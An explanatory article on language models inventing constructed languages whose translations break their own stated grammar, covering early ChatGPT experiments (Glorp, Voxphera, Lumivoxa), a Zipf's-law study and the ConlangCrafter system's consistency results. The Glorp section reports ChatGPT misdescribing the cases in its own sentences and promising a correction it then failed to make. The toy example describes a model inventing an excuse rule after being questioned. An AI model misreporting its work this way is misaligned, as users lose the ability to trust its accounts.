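# Confabulated rule systems in language models: invented languages that break their own stated grammar

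## What a confabulated rule system is

A language model asked to invent a language will usually produce a list of sounds, a grammar, a dictionary and a few translated sentences. A language that somebody devised on purpose, such as Esperanto or Tolkien's Quenya, is called a constructed language, or conlang, and the written description of its sounds, grammar and words is a language sketch. In sketches by language models, the parts often contradict each other. For example, the translations may use a word order that the grammar excludes, or one section of the grammar may make another impossible. A confabulated rule system is a set of rules that a model states fluently and confidently but contradicts in its own examples, word list or translations.

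A very small language is enough to show the effect. It has three rules:

1. The verb comes first in the sentence.
2. An adjective follows its noun.
3. A noun forms its plural with the ending *-ka*.

Its dictionary has six words: *tolu* "dog", *nemi* "bird", *pado* "big", *lume* "red", *mavo* "sleep" and *sero* "sing". Suppose a model writes all this down and then offers two translations.

| English | Translation | Gloss |
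|---|---|---|
| Big dogs sleep. | *Mavo toluka pado.* | sleep dog-PL big |
| Red birds sing. | *Lume nemika sero.* | red bird-PL sing |

The last column is a gloss, a set of English labels for each word and word part that linguists use to make a sentence in another language readable. (PL stands for "plural", and the hyphen separates the parts of a word.) *Mavo toluka pado* obeys all three rules. *Lume nemika sero* has the right plural, but it breaks the other two rules by putting the adjective before its noun and the verb last. The correct sentence would be *Sero nemika lume*. Without the gloss, a reader probably wouldn't notice the errors, because both sentences look equally foreign. The stated rule, which the model has put into words, is that verbs come first. In this sentence, the followed rule, meaning the pattern the text actually shows, is English word order.

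Linguists describe a language in layers. Phonology covers the sounds and how they combine; in the toy language, every syllable is a consonant plus a vowel. Morphology covers how words are built from morphemes, the smallest parts that carry meaning. *Toluka* has two morphemes, as does the English word "dogs", which Taguchi and Sproat (2025), in *Creating ConLangs to Probe the Metalinguistic Grammatical Knowledge of LLMs*, gloss as dog-PLUR. Syntax covers how words combine into phrases and sentences, including the rules about verbs and adjectives. The lexicon is the dictionary. One can test a syntax without invented words. In Taguchi and Sproat's example of a verb-first language, "the cat caught the fish" becomes "caught the cat the fish".

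A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or a fragment of one. It uses the text so far to compute which tokens are likely to come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, call chats path-dependent because earlier prompts and responses both help determine the next response. They add that a chatbot does not always take the most probable token and may choose at random among the top candidates. When a model has written "the verb comes first" and then translates a sentence, the rule is a few words of earlier text. Those words can make a verb-first sentence more likely, but generating text this way does not turn the grammar into a separate program that would reject a sentence with the verb in the wrong place. A model that writes out its reasoning before it answers can compare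 a draft with the rule, but it generates that comparison in the same way as the rest of the text.

### Confabulation in people and in language models

The term "confabulation" comes from neuropsychology. *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation*, a review of research on false memories, traces it to Korsakoff's descriptions of amnesic patients. In 1901 Bonhoeffer distinguished spontaneous confabulation, which occurs with dream-like ideas, from a "confabulation of embarrassment", in which the patient fills a gap in memory. Later researchers observed that questions can provoke the gap-filling kind, so it more closely resembles a chatbot's response to a prompt.

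In *Stranger than Fiction*, Bortolotti (2017) describes Henry, a patient whose memory is impaired after frontal brain damage. Henry has been married for thirty years and has four children, but when asked how long he has been married, he answers "4 months". When asked how he can have four children after four months, he says they are adopted, which is false. He is not lying, because he believes what he says. Healthy people do something similar. Bortolotti recounts the classic study in which Nisbett and Wilson had shoppers choose among four identical pairs of nylon stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair furthest to the right, but they explained the choice by features such as softness or colour, and none of them mentioned position.

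Bortolotti prefers to define confabulation by its lack of grounding in the relevant evidence rather than by falsehood, because a person without access to that evidence can still be right by accident.

Writers on language models do not agree on what "confabulation" means. The broadest definition comes from the US standards agency NIST, whose *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) applies the word to erroneous or false content that a system presents with confidence, including output that contradicts what the system has already written in the same context. Research papers use narrower definitions, and these conflict. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a confabulation is a fluent claim that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model given identical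 instructions sometimes names the right protein variant as the target of the drug sotorasib and sometimes a wrong one. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses nearly the opposite criterion, calling output a confabulation if it stays incorrect whatever one changes when running the model. *Confabulation* (2024) reports that much of the technical literature uses the word interchangeably with "hallucination".

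The dispute matters less for invented languages, because readers can see the contradiction in the text. A model may break the verb-first rule in a different way on each run or in the same way every time, and NIST's clause about contradicting earlier statements covers both cases. The clause is also easier to apply than Bortolotti's criterion, which depends on the grounds for a sentence, and readers cannot see those.

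*A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) collected confabulated answers from people by asking them questions they did not know the answer to. Their answers about rules and procedures used the field's vocabulary but got the content wrong. One person, asked about contributions to a Roth IRA (an American retirement account), made up a flat 15% tax on withdrawals and mandatory payouts at 65, using only proper financial terms. A grammar is also a body of rules, so correct linguistic terminology in a grammar sketch is weak evidence that the rules hold.

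### No outside truth

If a model gives the wrong plural for a French noun, it has hallucinated a fact, and French speakers or a dictionary can correct it. The toy language has no speakers, so *tolu* cannot be the wrong word for "dog", and the model's use of the language can be checked only against the model's own rules. *ConlangCrafter* (Alper, Yanuka and colleagues, 2025), which presents a system in which language models invent languages in stages, identifies this lack of ground truth as a main difficulty of evaluation.

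When a rule and a sentence conflict, no outside fact determines which of them is the mistake. One could repair *Lume nemika sero* or keep it and drop the verb-first rule, but the sentence and the rule can't both stand as they are. In practice, somebody has to give one side priority. The correction prompts in ConlangCrafter do so explicitly. For example, if a grammar conflicts with the phonology given as its background, the editing model may change the grammar but must leave the phonology alone.

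Invention is not a fault here, because the user asked for it. Alper and colleagues openly treat "hallucination" as a desirable feature for the task. An invented word for "dog" misleads nobody, and in Bortolotti's terms it resembles a fairy tale, which does not aim at accuracy. But a translation can be wrong, because it is presented as the way to say a sentence in the language just described.

Calling a broken translation a deception would need evidence beyond the translation itself. A liar knows the truth and means to hide it, and Bortolotti classes anyone who reports what they know to be untrue as lying, not confabulating. *Lume nemika sero* would look the same whether or not anything in the model amounted to such knowledge.

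### Where contradictions occur

A contradiction is a sentence, word or rule that cannot be correct if another stated rule is correct. It can occur in three places.

Two rules can contradict each other. Suppose the phonology of the toy language allows only the consonants p, t, d, m, n, l, r, s and v. All six dictionary words comply, but the plural ending *-ka* contains a k. Each rule looks fine in its own section, but together they make every plural impossible, so no translation of "dogs" can obey the whole sketch.

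A rule can conflict with its own example or with a dictionary entry. The model writes that adjectives follow their nouns, then illustrates this with *pado tolu*, "big dog", where the adjective *pado* comes first. Or its dictionary gives *tolun* for "dogs", a form its rules don't allow. A fault like this is local and easy to repair, but if it is left in, a later translation can copy it and break the rule again.

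**A later translation can contradict the rules**, as in *Lume nemika sero*. The sketch itself may be sound, but the model misapplies it.

A count of bad translations should separate two kinds of failure. The model may have misapplied a sound grammar, or the grammar may have made a correct translation impossible. The score alone does not show which happened, so ConlangCrafter checks the language sketch and the translations separately. A critic model examines a layer of the sketch by itself or against the other layers, and later compares each translation with the sketch. Alper and colleagues justify the early checks on the grounds that contradictions saved in the sketch could spread to later stages.

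### What is not a contradiction

If the toy language had a verb *vasi* "see", "dogs see birds" could be translated as either *Vasi toluka nemika* or *Vasi nemika toluka*. The three rules put the verb first and *-ka* on both nouns, but they do not settle whether the one who sees comes before the one who is seen. This kind of gap is called underspecification, and a new rule can fill it without contradicting the stated ones. Grammars that people write for real languages also have gaps, and a short sketch is bound to have many.

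ConlangCrafter's prompts penalize ambiguities less than contradictions. The critic model labels each problem in a description as an inconsistency, an error or an ambiguity. A description whose only problems are ambiguities should get 9 out of 10, and one with minor contradictions or errors should get 8. Similarly, the linguists who checked translations by hand were told to accept new words or grammar that agreed with the original sketch. They could even accept two translations that filled the same gap in different ways, because they judged each one against the sketch alone. That is fair for a test of single sentences, but if somebody keeps using the language, new sentences also have to follow any rules added to the sketch. Once the sketch includes "the one who sees comes first", a sentence with the opposite order contradicts it.

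If a user asks why *sero* stands at the end of *Lume nemika sero*, the model might reply that verbs of sound always close the sentence. As with Henry's adopted children, a new invention protects an earlier one. The verb-first rule already covered this sentence, so the exception doesn't fill a gap in the grammar, though it can look that way. Exceptions are fine in themselves (English has "children" and "geese"), and a sketch that included one for verbs of sound from the start would be consistent. This one is recognizable as an excuse because the model added it only after the user questioned the sentence. It may restore consistency on paper, but a model that did the same for every bad sentence would end up with a grammar that excludes nothing.

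A rule can also be rare among human languages without being wrong. Taguchi and Sproat observe that object-verb-subject order is much less widely attested than subject-object-verb order, although in principle an English sentence is no harder to rearrange into one than the other. ConlangCrafter's users can ask for much stranger rules. One specification required the words of every sentence to be in alphabetical order, and the system produced *janta kasa sake*, "the person sees the person", which obeys that rule. *Lume nemika sero* is a mistake because it breaks its own language's stated grammar, even though any English speaker would find its word order natural.

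### The objection from belief

Critics object that the word "confabulation" implies belief. Henry believes that his children are adopted, but it is far from clear that a language model believes anything about the verbs of its invented language.

Pantsar and Fabry make the most detailed case against the metaphor. They argue that a metaphor fails when its source is unclear or too unlike what it is meant to explain, and that this one has both faults. Researchers on human confabulation disagree about what it is. If the word is narrowed to false memories, it requires remembering events from one's own past, which chatbots don't have. People also confabulate, at least partly, to make sense of themselves in front of others, and Pantsar and Fabry see no evidence that chatbots do this. They write about factual mistakes, and a broken conlang sentence is not a factual mistake, but their argument applies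 equally to broken grammars because it depends on the difference between people and chatbots.

The case for "confabulation" as an improvement on "hallucination" shows only that "hallucination" is the worse term. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, used the choice between the two terms to argue for more precise metaphors. One reason *Confabulation* gives for the newer term is that it does not suggest sensory experience.

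The word "confabulation" can refer to a pattern of output, whether or not models have beliefs. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) discusses a "structural analog" of confabulation, in which a model generates plausible explanations that have no connection to the causal processes they are supposed to describe. The pattern is simpler in invented languages. The model states a rule fluently and without any sign of doubt, but also produces text that breaks it. Anyone can check for this by comparing the text with the rule.

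The reply seems sufficient, but used this way the word doesn't explain why the contradiction arose, and it doesn't justify using research on amnesic patients to predict what a model will do next. Pantsar and Fabry ask what would be lost if people stopped using mental metaphors for chatbot mistakes. In this case, perhaps only a short name would be lost. "Self-contradicting rule system" would do nearly as well, though it leaves out the fluency and confidence that make the contradictions easy to miss.

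## The first chatbot languages, 2022 and 2023

People began asking ChatGPT to invent languages within days of its release on 30 November 2022. Newer models have long since replaced the ones used in the experiments below, so the mistakes don't show what current models can do. The experiments are still worth reading closely because the experimenters published enough of the rules and sentences for anyone to compare them.

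### Glorp

Glorp is a language for beings made of slime. Black (2022) published an edited transcript of its creation, dated 4 December, as *I Taught ChatGPT to Invent a Language*. ChatGPT supplied most of the words and Black most of the grammar, after telling the chatbot not to improvise without permission. Glorp therefore mainly tests whether a model can keep to rules that a person has given it. Willison (2022) linked to the post in a blog entry, *6th December 2022*, and presented it as an example of what a user with deep knowledge of both language models and linguistics can achieve.

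The conversation began with ten nouns and ten verbs, including *plop* "water", *slop* "food", *plog* "drink" and *glog* "see". ChatGPT then proposed the case endings *-g*, *-s* and *-t* to show a noun's role in the sentence. Black replaced them with vowels: *-a* for the accusative (the direct object), *-e* for the genitive (the possessor) and *-i* for the instrumental (the means). The nominative (the subject) has no ending. "The slime eats the food with its mouth" is *Gloop splog slopa slurpi*.

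Black then added three more rules. In questions, the verb comes before the subject. An adjective comes directly before its noun and has the prefix *ip-*. A subordinate clause begins with the particle *blub*, which takes the case ending for the whole clause, as in *Gloop glog bluba trom plog plopa*, "The slime sees the tree drink the water".

ChatGPT got many short sentences right, but it also made mistakes from the start. It translated *Trom gloop troma?* as "Does the slime write the sky?", although *troma* is the accusative of "tree" and the word for "sky" is *floom*. Readers also noticed that *glom* meant both "house" and "walk", and that *trom* and *drom* had two meanings each. These double meanings don't contradict the grammar, because no rule of Glorp forbids a word from having two meanings, as "bat" does in English.

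The clearest failure came when Black asked for a new sentence with a subordinate clause. ChatGPT offered *Ipop gloop glog bluba plog plopa*, "The happy slime sees the water drink". Water is the subject of "drink", so it should be the nominative *plop*, but ChatGPT wrote *plopa* and labelled it nominative. Black explained that the nominative has no ending. ChatGPT promised a correction, then produced the same sentence with the same label. It wrote *bluba plop plog* only after Black corrected it again.

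ChatGPT's descriptions of its own sentences were no more reliable. It wrote that the sentence *Ipop gloop splog slopa* ("The happy slime eats food") used the accusative, genitive and instrumental cases, but the only case ending in it is the *-a* of *slopa*.

Black let some errors through. For "the earth's sky", ChatGPT first wrote *drome floom*, which is correct, and then *dromes floom* in what it called the complete sentence, which Black approved. The extra *-s* might be the genitive ending that Black had rejected earlier or the English possessive, but the transcript doesn't show which.

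Black also changed a rule to fit a mistake. When ChatGPT put the adjective *iploom* "bright" after its noun, Black remarked that random adjective order was okay. ChatGPT agreed that Glorp adjectives could go on either side of the noun, and its final summary of the grammar lists this as the rule. This exception was made after the fact, like the excuse about verbs of sound in the previous section. Black had invented the rule and was entitled to amend it, but the final summary doesn't show that ChatGPT had broken the original version.

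Black opens the post by asking whether ChatGPT could invent a self-consistent language and answers with an emphatic yes. Black's detailed remarks are more cautious, and the transcript supports them. Black describes the grammar as mostly correct but notes trouble with novel sentences, and near the end told ChatGPT that it had difficulty using the rules consistently.

Black was also impressed that ChatGPT could write a working Python program to translate Glorp into English. According to ChatGPT's description, the first version removes a final *-a*, *-e* or *-i* from each word and looks up the rest in a dictionary. Such a program treats *plop* and *plopa* alike, so it would translate the faulty sentence about the drinking water without detecting the error.

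### Spanish words and missing sounds

In February 2023, a language blogger let ChatGPT do more of the inventing. According to The Language Closet's *I asked ChatGPT to invent its own language (Pt 1)*, ChatGPT's first list of consonants had no *b*, *d*, *g*, *v* or *z*. The sample vocabulary resembled Spanish and needed sounds missing from the list, including the one Spanish writes as *ñ*. When the blogger pointed this out, ChatGPT added some voiced consonants but still left out *ñ*.

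A later attempt went back to the original consonants and introduced case particles and subject-object-verb order, but ChatGPT broke that word order in its example sentence within the same response. The blogger gives the correct version as *y-n cas-a grand-a tiene-y*, with the verb last. This fixes the word order, but *grand-a* still contains *g* and *d*, which were not in the list of sounds. Further prompting replaced the Spanish with English slang such as *smol* and *dawg*. The Language Closet concluded that mismatches between the words and the sound inventory were a persistent but probably fixable problem.

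ChatGPT could also produce an unknown language when nobody had asked for one. A commenter on *Teaching ChatGPT to Speak Kłeti*, a 2023 Language Hat post about a child's invented language, asked ChatGPT for a story in Kusaal, which has about half a million speakers. ChatGPT returned a story with an English translation, but the story was not in Kusaal, though it looked convincingly like an undiscovered West African language.

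### Voxphera, Vivenzia and Lumivoxa

In *"Genlangs" and Zipf's Law* (2023), Justin Diamond tested whether languages invented by GPT-4, then two weeks old, statistically resembled human languages. The first prompt told the model to invent a language with innovative rules, name it, write a few paragraphs with a translation, and then describe the grammar. The model therefore wrote the sample text first and had to fit the rules to it. A second prompt asked for a short story with a translation, and a third for a story as long as possible. Diamond repeated these until each language had at least 1,000 words of text, and studied the first three languages produced.

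All three languages have subject-verb-object order, like English. Diamond suggests that a model may change the forms of words more readily than the structure of sentences. The grammars otherwise differ a good deal, and so do the results of checking them.

Voxphera has four cases, three genders and two numbers, all shown by endings. The description gives none of these endings, so no one can show that a noun in the text has the wrong one, and most of the grammar is too underspecified to test.

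Vivenzia's verbs never change. A marker at the beginning of the sentence shows the tense: *Zovento* for the past, *Prenso* for the present and *Futuro* for the future. In the short story, only three of thirteen sentences start with one. Even if each marker also covers the sentences that follow it, the opening has the wrong marker, because it is marked as present while the English translation begins "Once upon a time" and continues in the past tense.

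Lumivoxa's rules contradict each other. Its verbs "are not conjugated for person or number", yet they take the prefix *p-* for the first person, *g-* for the second and *s-* for the third. One of its sentences also breaks the prefix rule. Past-tense verbs end in *-a*, so "danced" in "the trees danced with the wind" should begin with *s* and end with *a*. The whole sentence is *Zemira nar klovar u-tayra, grika frova zintis plamark*. The model did not provide a gloss, but no word in the sentence begins with *s*, so none can be the verb under the prefix rule.

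Diamond concedes that ChatGPT "made some mistakes in applying the rules of its own genlangs" (*genlang* is Diamond's word for an AI-generated language). Diamond gives no count of these mistakes, whereas Alper and colleagues later measured how often translations obeyed the grammar. Diamond still concludes that models can generate coherent languages "with consistent functionality". Taguchi and Sproat treat the study more modestly, as a proof of concept that a model can create a conlang in one go, and the samples support about that much.

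### Zipf's law and broken grammar

Diamond's main test was Zipf's law, a regularity in how often words occur. Rank the words of a long text from most to least frequent. The second word will occur roughly half as often as the first, the third about a third as often, and so on. In symbols, the frequency of the word at rank *r* is proportional to 1/*r*^α, where α is close to 1. The top of the list for the Brown Corpus, a collection of about a million words of American English, looks like this:

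| Rank | Word | Actual count | Top count divided by rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the | 69,971 | 69,971 |
| 2 | of | 36,411 | 34,986 |
| 3 | and | 28,852 | 23,324 |

Zipf's law is a rough fit even for ordinary English. *Large-Scale Analysis of Zipf's Law in English Texts* (Moreno-Sánchez, Font-Clos and Corral, 2016) tested three versions of the law on more than 30,000 books, and the best version fitted only a little over 40% of them.

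On a graph with logarithmic scales, a text that obeys the law perfectly forms a straight downward line. Diamond calculated a correlation for each text, where −1 is a perfect fit. The comparison texts were an old adventure novel, English written by ChatGPT, gibberish that ChatGPT wrote on request, and random English words from an online tool.

| Text | Correlation |
|---|---|
| English novel | −0.988 |
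| Voxphera | −0.967 |
| ChatGPT's English | −0.966 |
| Vivenzia | −0.963 |
| The three invented languages combined | −0.963 |
| Lumivoxa | −0.925 |
| ChatGPT's gibberish | −0.913 |
| Random English words | −0.838 |

Diamond concluded that the invented languages follow Zipf's law, with Lumivoxa as an outlier. But the correlations distinguish languages from gibberish less well than they appear to. Lumivoxa scores closer to the gibberish than to either of the other two invented languages. Because the words are sorted by frequency, counts can only fall or stay level as rank increases, which pushes the correlation towards −1 for almost any text.

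The main problem is that word counts contain no information about word order, and a better statistic would not solve it. In the small language from the previous section, the correct *Sero nemika lume* and the faulty *Lume nemika sero* contain the same three words. Shuffling the words within every sentence of a Voxphera story would not change any count, any rank or the correlation of −0.967.

Wrong endings can go undetected in the same way. Swapping *plop* and *plopa* throughout a correct Glorp text gives every sentence about water the wrong case, but the two words only exchange counts, so the curve does not change.

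Text can follow a Zipf-like curve without being in a language. *Random Text, Zipf's Law, Critical Length, and Implications for Large Language Models* (Berman, 2025) considers someone typing letters and spaces at random. With *A* equally likely letters, there are *A* possible one-letter words, *A*² two-letter words and so on, while the probability of any particular word shrinks by a constant factor with each added letter. Together these produce a power law with exponent α = log(*A*/*q*)/log *A*, where *q* is the chance that a keystroke is a letter and not a space. For 26 letters and a space on every fifth keystroke on average, α is about 1.07. Diamond's random English words were a weaker control than random typing, because a tool that draws whole words from a list wouldn't be expected to pick a few of them far more often than the rest.

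Ferrer-i-Cancho and Elvevåg (2010) challenged the random-typing argument in *Random Texts Do Not Exhibit the Real Zipf's Law-Like Rank Distribution*, using three statistical tests to show that the rank distributions of randomly typed texts do not match those of real texts. A careful frequency analysis can therefore distinguish random typing from English, but it can't distinguish an English book from the same book with the words in every sentence shuffled.

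Other statistics can do that. *Probing the Statistical Properties of Unknown Texts* (Amancio, Altmann and colleagues, 2013) compared books with shuffled copies that preserved all the word frequencies. Useful measures included how often a word occurs twice in a row and how often it appears beside the same few words. The paper applied the method to the Voynich manuscript, an undeciphered fifteenth-century book, and found that its word order was not random. Such a test could detect randomly ordered words in a chatbot language, but a text that consistently used English word order in a supposedly verb-first language would pass. Detecting that error requires comparing the sentences with the stated rule.

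### Verbs that take case

Conlangery, a podcast for people who construct languages, dismissed Diamond's study in its episode of 31 October 2023, *Can ChatGPT Create a Language?* The episode notes sum up the paper's claims with "It is not impressive." One criticism concerned verbs that inflect for case, a feature of Voxphera's grammar. Case normally belongs to nouns, and the host, George Corley, thought the feature's inclusion was a model error.

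A listener named Sofia answered on the episode's web page that Finnish verbs do take case when they are infinitives. In *Menemme kotiin nukkumaan*, "We're going home to sleep", both *kotiin* "home" and *nukkumaan* "to sleep" are in the illative, a case for movement into something. Sofia had also built a language in which fully inflected verbs take case to form subordinate clauses, so "I saw her go to the store" becomes something like "I saw, she went-ACCUSATIVE to the store". Corley replied that one could analyse such verbs as turning into nouns first, but he found the examples interesting and agreed that generalising about language is dangerous.

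A designer could adopt Sofia's system without contradicting Voxphera's grammar. The grammar's section on verbs covers tense, aspect, mood, person and number, and neither mentions nor excludes case. Corley's suspicion was a reasonable guess about where the rule came from, since a model that lists nouns, adjectives and verbs together and gives all of them case may well have been careless, but a rule written carelessly can still be consistent with the others.

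The same goes for Lumivoxa's case prefixes, which Taguchi and Sproat call typologically very unusual. The real fault is in its person prefixes, because the grammar rules out marking person on verbs two sentences before it introduces them. The prefixes would look unremarkable to most linguists, since a majority of the world's languages distinguish first, second and third person.

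## ConlangCrafter: how often translations obey the model's own grammar

In their paper on ConlangCrafter, published in July 2026 in the proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics, Alper and colleagues measured how many translations completely obeyed the language sketch, a kind of count that Diamond's study lacked. They had three models invent languages and translate the same ten English sentences into each one. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did everything in response to a single prompt, 32% of its translations passed, compared with 54% when it used ConlangCrafter's full sequence of prompts and checks.

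### Writing the language in layers

ConlangCrafter sends a long series of prompts to one language model and stores the answers in the language sketch. Later prompts include the relevant parts of the sketch. The phonology comes first, because words are built from its sounds. The grammar comes before the lexicon, because the grammar's example sentences supply the first dictionary entries.

For the phonology, the model first writes a checklist of ten questions about sound systems, such as, perhaps, how many vowels the language has, with five possible answers to each. A random number generator picks the answers, and the model writes a sound system to fit them, with charts of the consonants and vowels, the permitted syllables, and any stress or tone. In another prompt, Alper and colleagues ask the model how long the words tend to be, because the languages otherwise tended to end up with one-syllable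 words.

If the model filled in its own checklist, the languages would resemble each other. Models can describe many types of language, but they tend to pick similar features on every run. The random number generator therefore chooses the features, and the model turns them into a language.

The grammar starts with another checklist and ten more random answers. The model writes a summary with a glossed example beside every statement, adds sections on whatever the summary left out, and merges the two. The merging prompt includes an instruction to amend any contradictions without explaining the amendments, so the finished grammar does not show which rules the model changed. The prompts for phonology and grammar also include a request for a few unusual or surprising features.

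The lexicon begins as a list of the words in the examples. The model must define any of these words it had left undefined. It then adds words until the list has at least 100 entries.

A user's requirements take priority over the random answers. For instance, Alper and colleagues asked for a language without consonants and for one for an alien cephalopod that communicates through colours and gestures. They print sample sentences from both but consider it an open problem to measure how faithfully the system follows such requests.

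### The critic and the editor

After writing each part of the sketch, the model has to check it. Given a critic prompt, it has to score the part from 1 to 10 and list every problem, with a proposed correction and a priority for each. The same model then gets an editor prompt to write a corrected version, which it checks using the critic prompt again.

The loop stops after ten rounds, or earlier if the score reaches a threshold of 9 for the sketch or 10, the maximum, for a translation. (The paper says the score must "exceed" the threshold, but no score can exceed 10.) A score of 9 allows ambiguities, so a sketch can still have gaps when the loop stops.

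For example, in the version of the toy language whose phonology has no *k*, a critic should report that the plural ending *-ka* breaks this rule and propose another, such as *-ta*. The editor would then change *toluka* to *toluta*, and all later translations could use a plural that the phonology allows.

Alper and colleagues base this design on the observation that evaluating a text is often easier than producing it. That is plausible for a fault like *-ka*, since a critic can check the sounds in each ending against the chart. But a critic that is the same model as the writer may overlook the same faults, and nothing in the loop makes the editor fix a fault that the critic never lists.

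The editor depends heavily on the critic's list of problems. According to the paper, the editor also receives the language sketch, but the printed prompt for correcting translations has slots only for the translation and the critic's assessment. Unless the sketch remained in the conversation from an earlier step, the editor could not look up a rule that the critic had misreported. The printed prompts are also inconsistent about the phonology score, which the critic gives out of 10 but the editor prompt describes as out of 5. This is probably harmless, because the editor works from the list of problems.

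All this checking uses many tokens. With DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, inventing one language and translating the ten sentences took about 660,000 tokens and cost about four dollars. A sketch without the loops or translations took about 70,000 tokens. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash used an average of 2.15 million tokens per language, mostly for translation and the loops.

### Translation and the single-prompt baseline

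The model receives the phonology, grammar and lexicon along with the English sentence, and returns a translation and a gloss. It may also add new words and grammar rules, but it must justify each new rule. Alper and colleagues call this "constructive translation". For example, the toy language has no word for "water", so a model could add *lipo*, which uses only permitted sounds and syllables. It could not justify a new rule that puts the verb last. The critic and editor then work on the translation as they did on the sketch.

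A translation can also lose part of the original meaning. Alper and colleagues translate "She will give him water" into one of their sample languages, with the gloss "FUT give 3S.AGT 3S.PAT 3S.PAT". FUT marks the future, 3S.AGT the person who gives, and each 3S.PAT a third party affected by the action. The gloss has no word for water, though perhaps the second 3S.PAT stands for it, in which case the sentence means something like "She will give him it".

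No earlier system invented whole languages in this way, so Alper and colleagues made their own baseline, a single prompt for the sounds, the grammar, at least 100 words and the ten translations. The model may still invent extra words and rules for the translations, but it gets no checklist, random choices or critic.

The baseline differs from the full system in two other ways. Its prompt doesn't include an instruction to use unusual features, so the model can invent an easy language. The prompt also contains the test sentences from the start, so the model can design a grammar to suit them, whereas ConlangCrafter writes the sketch before it translates anything. Both differences should make consistency easier for the baseline, which makes the full system's higher scores more impressive. However, the baseline's scores don't measure how well one prompt would do at the full system's harder task.

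### Counting consistent translations

The test used 20 languages from the full system for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 24 for DeepSeek-R1 and 16 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Alper and colleagues had already discarded the 5 to 10% of outputs that did not follow the required format. The ten sentences cover different constructions, including a question, a future tense and a phrase giving a location. "Give me the red bird!" needs a command, an adjective and a recipient, while "I do not see three cats" needs a negative, a number and possibly a plural.

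The model translates each sentence separately. Words or rules it invents for one sentence do not go into the sketch before the next, so the test measures only whether its translations follow the original sketch.

Alper and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 as the judge so that no model would grade its own work. For each translation, o3 received the sketch, the English sentence, the translation with its gloss, and any new words and rules. It had to list all linguistic problems, label each one minor, moderate or major, and then give a verdict.

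| Verdict | Problems found | Counts as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | None | Yes |
| Mostly consistent | Only minor ones, or one moderate one | No |
| Inconsistent | Any major one, or several moderate ones | No |

A language's translation consistency rate is the share of its ten translations that o3 judged consistent. Alper and colleagues average this rate over all the languages in a setting.

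A single minor problem disqualifies a translation, even though the judge prompt defines minor problems as cosmetic ones that affect neither comprehension nor linguistic accuracy. If a model translated "Big dogs sleep" correctly as *Mavo toluka pado* but left the label PL out of the gloss, the sentence could score the same as *Lume nemika sero*, which breaks two of the three grammar rules. So when the rate is 54%, some of the other 46% of translations may follow the grammar and have only a badly labelled gloss. Alper and colleagues acknowledge that their measure penalizes minor and major errors equally.

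### Results for three models

The full system scored higher than the single prompt for all three models. The numbers after the ± signs are standard errors, which show how much an average might vary with a different sample of languages.

| Model | Single prompt | Full system | *p*-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.32 ± 0.05 | 0.54 ± 0.05 | 0.023 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.21 ± 0.04 | 0.39 ± 0.05 | 0.014 |
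| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.30 ± 0.04 | 0.38 ± 0.04 | 0.294 |

A *p*-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two methods were equally good. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the gains for Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 are significant and the gain for Gemini 2.5 Flash is not. The evidence is only moderately strong, because a strict correction for making three comparisons would lower the threshold to about 0.017, and only DeepSeek-R1 would pass.

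Only Gemini 2.5 Pro was clearly more consistent than Flash, although Alper and colleagues write that both of the stronger models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, performed better. With the full system, DeepSeek-R1 and Flash scored almost the same (0.39 and 0.38), and with the single prompt DeepSeek-R1 scored lowest of the three.

Even in the best result, nearly half the translations have some fault. All the translations had been through the critic loop, which was supposed to continue until the critic gave a score of 10 out of 10. Either the critic passed translations that o3 later faulted, or the loop ran out of rounds before the editor had fixed them. If the critic did pass them, it may sometimes have been right, since o3 was a strict judge.

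The system's other aim was variety. To measure it, o3 classified each language by 16 features from the World Atlas of Language Structures, a database of the world's languages. The features include word order, tone and the number of cases. The diversity score is the average share of features on which two languages differ:

*D* = 2/(*N*(*N* − 1)) × Σ *d*ij/16

Here *N* is the number of languages, *d*ij is the number of features on which languages *i* and *j* differ, and the sum runs over all pairs. Two languages that differ in four features are 0.25 apart. Twenty languages make 190 pairs.

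Languages produced by the single prompt scored from 0.25 to 0.35, and those from the full system scored from 0.56 to 0.60. The score for 1,874 real languages is 0.43, so ConlangCrafter's languages differ from each other more than real languages do. Part of the gain over the single prompt may come from asking for unusual features. Two linguists checked the classifications and found 91% correct, excluding missing and underspecified features.

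### What each part adds

Alper and colleagues ran an ablation to see what each part of the system contributes. They started with the single prompt and added the parts one at a time, using 20 languages from Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Version | Diversity | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 0.26 ± 0.02 | 0.32 ± 0.05 |
| Separate steps | 0.52 ± 0.01 | 0.40 ± 0.05 |
| Separate steps and random features | 0.60 ± 0.02 | 0.43 ± 0.05 |
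| Full system, with critic and editor | 0.58 ± 0.01 | 0.54 ± 0.05 |

Most of the variety came from dividing the work into steps. The largest gain in consistency, 0.11, came with the critic and editor. Assuming the samples are independent, the standard error of that gain is about 0.07, so the gain is suggestive but could be partly luck. The experiment also didn't combine the critic with the single prompt, so it can't show whether checking and rewriting would have helped a language that the model wrote all at once.

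In the ablation, consistency rises from 0.32 to 0.40 and then to 0.43 as the separate steps and random features are added, though the second rise is too small to mean much. According to the paper's text, however, these additions reduce consistency, "as expected", because more diverse languages may be logically harder. Evidence that variety reduces consistency comes from a different experiment, on temperature.

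### Variety against consistency

Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a model picks the next token. At temperature *T*, the model raises each token's probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. Lowering the temperature shifts probability toward the likeliest token, while raising it spreads probability more evenly across all tokens.

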